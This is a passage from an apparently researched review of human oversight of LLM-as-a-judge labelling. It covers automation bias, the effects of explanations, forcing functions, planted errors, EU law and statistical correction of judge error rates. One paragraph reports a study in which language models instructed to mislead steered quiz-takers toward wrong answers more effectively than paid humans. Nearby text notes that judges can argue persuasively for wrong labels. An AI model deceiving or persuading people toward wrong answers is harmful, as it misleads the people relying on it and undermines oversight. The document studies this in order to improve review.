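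The same researchers then showed 5,151 people one prepared chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or medicine. Some people also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage or a phrase in the answer, which was unrelated to whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect answers at 3.62. The confidence indicator therefore influenced ratings about as much as correctness did, though neither had much effect.

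Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot slightly more when they saw its confidence in words, such as "high confidence", than when they saw a percentage. Greater trust is a poor reason to prefer words, since reviewers are there to find errors. The experiment measured opinions about a single answer, so it doesn't show which format would lead to better data labels.

Some evidence favours displaying confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help with confidence scores improved diagnoses more than AI help without them. In the paper's own quiz experiment, however, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched answers, and the quality of its explanation mattered more. Displaying confidence might therefore work well for a narrow task with a reliable score and fail for another task, so a small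 trial is more useful than a general rule.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation may help a reviewer follow the judge's argument, but it can also make a wrong label more convincing. It may leave out what led to the verdict, a problem that *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls rationalization bias.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answer themselves. High-school graduates saw answers by DeepSeek R1 to hard science and maths problems, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The acceptance rates for wrong answers in this table follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

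| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't clearly support this, since people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate. The kinds of mistakes did differ, as one-sided explanations mainly led people to accept more answers, while two-sided ones led them to accept fewer wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, all these differences are uncertain.

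Two-sided arguments can also make people doubt answers they would have got right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. People saw GPT-4o's arguments for an answer, against it, or both, and their ratings were compared with earlier ones given without arguments. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by nearly half a point, and an argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a full point.

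When people saw both arguments, their ratings for correct answers fell by about 0.7 points and their ratings for wrong answers hardly changed, so the arguments made right and wrong answers look more alike. The type of question may explain why these results differ from those of Palod and colleagues. People already know a lot about everyday situations, so a clever objection can easily mislead them. On an exam problem they can't solve, an objection may be the only sign that something is wrong.

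Explanations can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's prediction and 48.8% of the time after also seeing an explanation, but they were more confident after the explanation.

The risk is greater if a model is instructed to mislead. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better than paid people at steering quiz-takers towards wrong answers. A judge normally has no such instruction, but it can argue just as fluently for a label it got wrong.

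A second model may not be much harder to persuade than a human reviewer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that work with images as well as text. The judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was included.

### Evidence that people will open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and links to sources in a large preregistered experiment. According to Palod and colleagues, the explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while the links reduced reliance on wrong ones. People clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so some of the benefit may have come from just seeing the links.

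In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues put two short documents behind boxes on the same screen as the model's verdict. This time, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only 3 of the 208 participants never opened any. The tasks differ in other ways, but easy access is a likely reason for the improvement. A project can do the same with little effort by putting the relevant passage beside the item instead of linking to it.

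People were less likely to open all the evidence if they also had an explanation (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without one). This did not significantly change how often they used the model's wrong verdicts. Some participants said that comparing an explanation with the evidence helped them spot errors in the model's logic.

Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. The judge may also quote a passage accurately but leave out the sentence that contradicts it. Reviewers who can open the full source, or run their own search as they could at Google DeepMind, are more likely to find what the judge missed.

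## Procedures and laws that require human review

The simplest way to require human review is to put two buttons beside the judge's label, one to confirm it and one to modify it. Dietz and colleagues warn that reviewers can start to agree passively as they tire and the task becomes repetitive, so that the final labels come to mirror the judge's. They call this the rubber-stamp effect and suggest measuring it by having people label the same items entirely by hand and comparing the two sets of labels.

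Approving labels without checking them does more damage if a project feeds reviewers' corrections back to the judge as examples, which often happens, according to the University of New Hampshire article. The judge can then learn to repeat mistakes that reviewers let through.

Some governments already use accept-or-reject screens for serious decisions. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prison inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest, but don't prove, that officials approve ratings without properly checking them. If RisCanvi rates most inmates as low-risk, officials may be right to agree with it most of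 the time. Agreeing is also less work, because a second person must validate any change to a rating. Reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study likewise rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more effort.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Agudo and colleagues copied the two-button screen and paired it with a fictitious AI to test whether people do better if they have to judge a case before seeing the AI's rating. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. The AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third, where it contradicted the witnesses.

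Half the participants saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or modified it, then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The other half gave their own judgement first. Participants could choose high, medium or low when giving a judgement or changing the AI's rating. The table shows the results for the case where the AI was wrong. The "medium" row follows from the other figures.

| When the AI was wrong | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
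|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgement | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Right when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Changed the AI's rating to "medium" | 46.1% | 43.2% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's rating were 66% accurate. After they saw it, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% for people who saw the rating first.

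Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, contrary to the University of New Hampshire article's claim that this research found people usually agree blindly with a wrong judge. Most of the mistakes were "medium" ratings, halfway between the AI and the witnesses, which looks more like anchoring than automation bias. Some participants may also have thought that the AI had information the witnesses didn't, which would make "medium" a fairly reasonable answer, although the experiment counted it as wrong.

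Seeing the AI's output first helped when the AI was right. In their own judgements, 63.2% of the people who saw the output first were right about both of the cases the AI got right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. If each person's two answers were independent, accuracy per case would be about 80% for people who saw the output first and 59% for people who judged first. Averaged over all three cases, the two groups would then be about equally accurate, at 65% and 62%.

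The second experiment was larger and more precise. It had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and used nine cases, with no ambiguous statements. Participants gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 (innocent) to 100 (guilty). The AI was wrong about three of the cases.

| Average judgement of guilt | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, witnesses suggest innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
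| AI wrong, witnesses suggest guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| AI right, witnesses suggest innocence | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| AI right, witnesses suggest guilt | 77.8 | 81.3 |

On average, a wrong rating moved people 9.55 points away from what the witnesses suggested, and a right one moved them 2.75 points towards it. Seeing the AI's rating first would therefore do more harm than good if the AI was wrong in more than about 22% of cases (2.75 / (2.75 + 9.55)). This figure is rough because neither difference in the cases where the AI was right was statistically significant on its own.

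Judging first again failed to protect the final decision from the AI's errors. When people confirmed or modified the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who had seen the AI's ratings first. But Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw an algorithm's estimate and then answered again. The evidence on letting people revise their answers is therefore mixed.

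#### Keeping the first answer

A project that asks reviewers for an initial answer should keep that answer even if they later revise it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. The *WhoSaidIt* project used a similar procedure for more than 10,000 items. Its expert reviewed only disagreements between annotators and models, so a project that copies this design should also have the expert review some items on which they agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

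The main cost is that people have to label every item from scratch, at $0.50 per item in the illustrative budget, compared with $0.30 for checking a suggested label. For 10,000 items, the initial labels would cost $5,000. If people and the judge disagreed on 20% of items and a second person settled each disagreement for another $0.50, the total would be $6,100, including $100 for the judge. This is about twice the cost of full review but much less than the $15,000 for three human labels on every item. Langner and colleagues' annotators were also slower without the model's labels.

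### Making people stop and think

Asking for an initial answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person thinks about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on 199 people with a simulated AI. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

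Some people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these three designs with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The figures are for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
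|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% with the ordinary displays to 67% with the forcing designs, which cancelled most of the gain. The forcing designs may still be worthwhile for a labelling project if the judge's errors are systematic and the reviewers' are not.

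Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for making people answer first. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the results combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly. The 30-second wait might work as well as answering first, but it would add 83 hours over 10,000 items.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing designs when choosing the best complete replacement, where only they improved significantly. When spotting which ingredient to remove, they improved about as much (from 8% to 29%) as people who don't enjoy mental effort (from 9% to 26%). A reviewer's task of deciding whether a label is wrong is closer to the spotting task.

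*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later, less encouraging study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions with a real language model. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, and had the model put errors into three of the five. Before deciding whether the work was ready, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

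People who answered the assumption questions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if questions missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who were given no questions. The paper recommends the assumption questions for reducing over-reliance, but these results don't establish that they work better than no questions.

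An additional analysis, which adjusted for differences between people, ranks the four groups' accuracy in exactly the reverse order and suggests that the assumption questions made people less accurate than having no questions. It also reverses the effect of the tasks, making the ones with errors look easier, so someone may have coded the outcome backwards. Until that is clear, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the questions. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, even though people who answered them missed the most errors.

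### Warnings and training

Warning reviewers about over-reliance takes almost no effort, so it would be a good remedy if it worked. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning on six analysts who labelled the topics in school improvement plans from Missouri. Each analyst labelled some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and the warning. The warning explained anchoring, said researchers had found evidence of it when annotators saw a model's suggestions, and asked the analysts to be "extra critical".

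| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (0 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words labelled per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The suggestions raised agreement with the model by about 19 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by only 2 points. Because there were only six analysts, the warning's true effect could be somewhat larger, but there is no sign that it restored independent judgement.

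Surprisingly, the warned analysts were also the fastest. Akter and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have relied on the model despite the warning. Practice may also explain their speed because, according to the paper, analysts worked alone first, then with suggestions, and last with the warning. In an earlier stage, when analysts drew up lists of topics, the time taken did not differ statistically significantly between people with and without help.

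Those lists also give little reason to trust the warning. Two analysts who worked without the model's list produced 15 topics, of which 4 matched the model's. Two who saw the list without the warning produced 8 topics, with 3 matches, and two who saw it with the warning produced 11, with 7 matches. This is the opposite of what the warning was supposed to achieve, though groups of two can differ for many reasons.

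Akter and colleagues found no significant difference in how often analysts used each of the 13 final topics with or without suggestions. They take this as a sign that the analysts did not over-rely on the model much. But a topic's total can stay the same while many labels change, for example if suggestions lead analysts to add "attendance" to five paragraphs and leave it out of five others. The result is therefore reassuring for a study that only counts topics, but much less so for a training dataset. Vicente and Matute's experiments with simulated medical advice found only mixed evidence that general warnings help.

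#### Reading about AI or practising with it

A short text about ChatGPT did not reduce students' over-reliance on its wrong answers, though training might still do more than a warning. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested the text on 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. The students worked through eight maths puzzles with real answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, some spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading an explanation of how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it sensibly. The rest read only a brief general introduction.

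Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, not a significant difference from the 55.9% accepted by the others. But they rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, a significant difference from the others' 19.1%. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

By the earlier break-even formula, the text would have raised the error rate at which review starts to help from about 30% to 42%. Both figures are too low, because students who rejected a wrong answer often chose another wrong one. Across both groups, students solved only 15% of the puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong.

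The experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because students who rejected ChatGPT's answer then chose from four options that did not include it. A student who rejected a correct answer in order to work through the puzzle could not return to it, whereas a reviewer normally could. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier studies in which a short text did reduce over-reliance, so their result doesn't rule out that better material could help.

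Training people through practice looks more promising than giving them something to read. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils discussed common problems in language models' answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the answer and improving the prompt. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. The researchers had made half of these prompts too vague.

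Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who did not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed to begin with. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker pupils, the results would overstate the workshop's benefit. Asking a chatbot better questions is also different from checking thousands of labels. Still, a two-hour workshop would take up little of each reviewer's time on a large project, and reviewers could practise on the judge's past mistakes.

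### Planting errors to measure attention

None of these remedies measures how many errors reviewers miss. Dietz and colleagues propose borrowing a method from security work, in which project staff add known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. For labelling, this means changing some correct labels to wrong ones or adding difficult items designed to mislead. The researchers do not test this proposal.

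The arithmetic is simple. If reviewers see *n* planted errors and accept a share *u* of them, then *u* estimates the undercorrection rate. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from chance, is roughly

√(*u*(1 − *u*)/*n*)

Suppose a project plants 50 wrong labels and reviewers accept 15. The estimated undercorrection rate is 30%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 17% to 43%. With 200 planted errors and 60 accepted, the interval narrows to 24% to 36%.

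Reviewers' miss rate on planted errors also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the planted errors and find 700 of the judge's own errors. If they miss real errors at the same rate, those 700 are 70% of the total, so there were 1,000 errors and 300 are still in the data. With 50 planted errors, the interval around the miss rate gives a range of about 140 to 530 remaining errors.

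The 700 must count only real errors, and reviewers usually change more labels than that because they also change some correct ones. If the other 9,000 labels in a set of 10,000 were correct and reviewers wrongly changed 5% of them, that would add 450 changes, for a total of 1,150. Before the project uses this estimate, someone other than the reviewers has to check a sample of the changes, which also shows how often reviewers wrongly change correct labels.

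Planted errors are much less useful for judging individual reviewers. A reviewer who misses 3 out of 10 planted errors could have a true miss rate from about 7% to 65%, so it would be unfair to dismiss someone for that result. Dietz and colleagues suggest rewarding people who find the errors. Beck and colleagues' small bonus for accuracy had no clear effect, though paying reviewers for each planted error they find might work better.

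#### Choosing realistic mistakes

Planted errors give an accurate estimate of the miss rate only if they are as hard to spot as the judge's real errors. Randomly changing labels tends to create obvious errors, such as a "harmful" label on a recipe. Beck and colleagues' reviewers caught most copying errors but missed most rule errors. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of obvious errors and 70% of rule errors. If the judge's errors are half of each kind, the true miss rate is 45%, but a project that plants only obvious errors will estimate 20%.

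The judge's real mistakes are the best material, but they are expensive to collect. If the judge is wrong on 10% of items, a project has to label about 2,000 items by hand to find 200 mistakes. At three labels per item and $0.50 per label, that costs $3,000, as much as reviewing the entire illustrative dataset of 10,000 items. Writing 200 errors that imitate the judge's known mistakes, as Beck and colleagues did, is much cheaper. Showing them to reviewers adds $60, at $0.30 each.

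Planting errors also makes errors more common. People tend to miss a smaller share of targets when targets are frequent, so the measured miss rate may be lower than it would be without the planted errors. But planted errors may also help by keeping reviewers alert for as long as the project uses them. The project must keep a list of the planted errors and restore the correct labels afterwards, or the errors will remain in the data.

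### Dividing the work differently

A project can have people decide what a score should depend on, instead of having them check the finished score. Dietz's *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a prototype that does this for evaluating long answers, such as several chatbots' replies to the same question. A person lists the pieces of information that a good answer should contain, which search researchers call nuggets, and the language model looks for them in every answer.

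In Dietz's example, an expert reads answers about demand for avocados. The tool hides the names of the systems and should show their answers in random order, so that a favourite gets no advantage. The work then goes as follows:

1. The expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and adds a note that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime.
2. The model rewrites the note as a question about how rising demand has contributed to crime. The expert can edit the wording.
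3. The expert marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
4. The tool shows which answers contain the nugget, with quotes and a grade from 1 to 5. If the wording catches too much or too little, the expert changes it.
5. The model grades every answer on every nugget, and the tool combines the grades into a ranking of the systems.

The model can tidy up the expert's wording but cannot propose a nugget. This removes the most direct source of anchoring, because the expert sees no suggested criteria while deciding what matters. It also makes scores easier to question, because the expert can see which nuggets a low-ranked system's answers lack and look at the supporting quotes.

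This is a plausible design, but Dietz doesn't report a user study, so there is no evidence yet that it produces better labels than ordinary review or takes less time. Some older problems could also return. The expert forms criteria while reading the systems' answers, and may not think of an important fact that all of them leave out. Someone still has to check the model's matches, and that person will see the model's grade before deciding whether it is right. But checking a match is easier than judging a whole essay, and *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

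In the last stage of Dietz's procedure, the expert compares the final ranking with their own impression of the systems and adjusts the weights of the nuggets. This may reveal a badly worded nugget, but an expert who keeps adjusting until the ranking looks right will end up with one that confirms what they already believed. It would be safer to set the nuggets and weights on some questions and then test them on others.

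The amount of human work per answer depends mainly on how many answers there are to each question, because nuggets don't carry over to new questions. If writing a set of nuggets takes 20 minutes, that is 24 seconds per answer when 50 systems answered the question, and ten minutes per answer when only two did. The method is therefore well suited to exams and comparisons between chatbots, but poorly suited to labelling unrelated social media posts.

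### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers, usually the developers, to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names and describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

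Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The analysts in Akter and colleagues' study had just read an explanation of anchoring, but their labels still moved most of the way towards the model's. A provider that only added a warning would probably not meet the wider duty to make oversight effective, but Article 14 doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness. It sets no limit on the share of errors that reviewers may miss, and doesn't require them to form a judgement before seeing the system's.

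Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses. In education, these include systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, decide on admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. A language model that marks students' exams would therefore normally be high-risk, even if a teacher confirms each mark.

The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only look for departures from a person's earlier decisions and don't replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review. One example in the preamble is a system that checks a teacher's marks afterwards and flags possible inconsistencies. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar order, in which the person decides first and the AI gives a second opinion. The exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

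Most dataset labelling falls outside these duties. Annex III doesn't list it as a use, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as most research and development before a product reaches the market. Two kinds of labelling project should still take care:

- Annex III covers systems that evaluate workers' performance. A judge that grades human annotators, like the one on Meta's labelling platform, could be high-risk if an employer used it in the EU to assess them.
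- Article 10 sets standards for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, and mentions annotation and labelling explicitly. A company that trains an exam-marking system on reviewed labels has to answer for the quality of those labels, even if the judge that suggested them was not high-risk.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including exam marking, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

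#### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee click "confirm" on each automated decision.

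Under the guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The guidelines also tell organisations to record the extent of human involvement and the stage at which it happens. The stage matters because people's answers in Agudo and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on whether they had seen the AI's rating.

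The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A university whose staff nearly always approve a language model's marks could face a comparable argument. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

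A low rate of changes doesn't show whether human review is meaningful, because reviewers should rarely need to change an excellent judge's labels. How many realistic planted errors they catch would be much better evidence. For most datasets, the question won't arise under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a label on a comment in a training set is seldom used to decide anything about the person who wrote it. It could arise if a platform used the same label to close that person's account.

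## Using an independent human sample to correct the judge

Many projects need an accurate overall figure, such as the share of posts that are harmful, more than they need every label to be right. They can correct that figure using a small independent sample, labelled by people who haven't seen the judge's output, and leave the individual labels unchanged. This differs from the Alternative Annotator Test, which tests whether a judge can replace an annotator.

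Adding more judges does not replace the human sample. Kohli tried established methods of combining the nine judges' votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that flags harmful posts. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful posts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless posts that it leaves alone. The flagged posts are a mixture of harmful posts it caught and harmless posts it flagged by mistake:

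observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 30% of 10,000 posts as harmful, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the true rate is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. The raw figure is 1.5 times the true rate. This judge overstates the rate whenever fewer than 60% of posts are harmful, because its false alarms then outnumber its misses.

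Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language models. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of post. A judge that flags posts at random has a *J* of 0, which makes the formula undefined. When *J* is small, slight errors in the estimated sensitivity or specificity produce large errors in the result.

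### What influenced reviewers do to the correction

A project has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, so the correction can only be as accurate as those labels. Suppose a random sample of 300 of the posts contains 60 harmful ones, and the judge misses 6 of them and wrongly flags 36 of the 240 harmless ones. If reviewers label the sample correctly without seeing the judge's labels, their labels will reveal all 42 mistakes. If they see the judge's labels first, they might adopt two-thirds of its mistakes, accepting 24 of the false alarms and 4 of the misses.

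| | Blind labels | Influenced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that people call harmful | 60 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 54 | 78 |
| Posts that people call harmless | 240 | 220 |
| Of these, left alone by the judge | 204 | 208 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 97.5% |
| Apparent specificity | 85% | 94.5% |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 26.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15% to 25% | 24% to 29% |

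The corrected rate of 26.7% is the influenced reviewers' own rate, 80 out of 300, so the correction removes only a third of the judge's bias. Because the judge looks more accurate, the interval is also about half as wide as the one from independent reviewers, and it excludes the true rate of 20%. Someone comparing the two results would probably trust the wrong one. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, showing reviewers suggestions inflated GPT-4's F1 scores in the same way.

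Blind labels can be wrong too. An appendix to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to annotators who make mistakes. If they are right about 95% of harmful posts and 95% of harmless ones, they will call 23% of these posts harmful when the true share is 20%. A project that knows its annotators' error rates can correct for them, but correcting the judge's error rates as well requires the annotators' mistakes to be unrelated to the judge's once the true label is taken into account. This assumption always fails when annotators see the judge's labels, and blind labelling makes it more plausible without guaranteeing it.

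### Getting more from the same human labels

If the 300 posts are a random sample, the share that people call harmful is already an unbiased estimate of the true rate. The sensitivity and specificity correction ignores this information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared it with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human rate and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample:

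estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people call 22% of the sample harmful, while the judge flags 33% of the sample and 30% of the other posts. The sample seems to contain slightly too many posts of the kind the judge flags, so the 22% figure is probably a little high. The basic method sets *λ* to 1 and lowers the estimate to 19%. A tuned version, PPI++, uses the *λ* that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.55 for this judge, and gives 20.4%.

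Chen and colleagues' variance formulas give the following margins of error for the 10,000 posts, with a blind sample of 300:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| Human sample alone | 20% | ±4.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 20% | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | 20% | ±4.2 points |
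| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 20% | ±3.5 points |

The estimate from the uncorrected labels looks by far the most precise, but it is ten points off. The classic correction is unbiased but less precise than using the human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows when the correction is more precise. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

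The same paper gives an example in which about 200 human labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. That figure is a poor guide for planning other projects, because the judge in the example flags 30% of items and has a specificity of 70%. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because it falls below zero. If the judge flagged 50% of items instead, the paper's formula would give an interval about 21 points wide from the same number of labels.

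One advantage of the classic correction is that the sample needn't have the same mix of labels as the dataset. If half the posts in the sample were harmful, the judge would flag 52.5% of it. Basic prediction-powered inference would then estimate 50% + 30% − 52.5%, or 27.5%, while the classic correction would still give 20%.

### When error rates change between systems

That advantage tempts people to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them, which is safe only if the rates are the same for every source of text. There is good evidence that they differ. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that language-model judges favoured search systems that used language models to rank their results. Error rates measured on ordinary systems would also not have corrected the score of one search system the paper cites, which was built to exploit a publicly known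 judge and came 5th under automatic evaluation but 28th under manual assessment.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of judge error rates across models can make a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Mistral Large judged the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded a tie. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

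Measuring each model's error rates separately removed the false certainty, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, also with separate samples, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and its interval still missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends checking *J* for each system, and how much it differs between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the comparison is right. On maths questions, the models' accuracy was almost identical and *J* did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two systems are close, it's worth paying for a separate human sample from each.

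### How many human labels to collect

Kim's May 2026 paper gives a method for choosing the sample size in advance. The judge first rates all *N* items, and people then rate a random subset. The project team sets each item's chance of selection.

The estimate starts with a prediction of the human rating for every item, based on the judge's rating. Where a person has rated the item, the estimate adds the difference between the real rating and the prediction, divided by the item's chance of selection. If people rate one item in 20, each difference counts for 20 items. Because the project sets the chances itself, the estimate remains valid even if the predictions are poor, though a poor judge makes it less precise.

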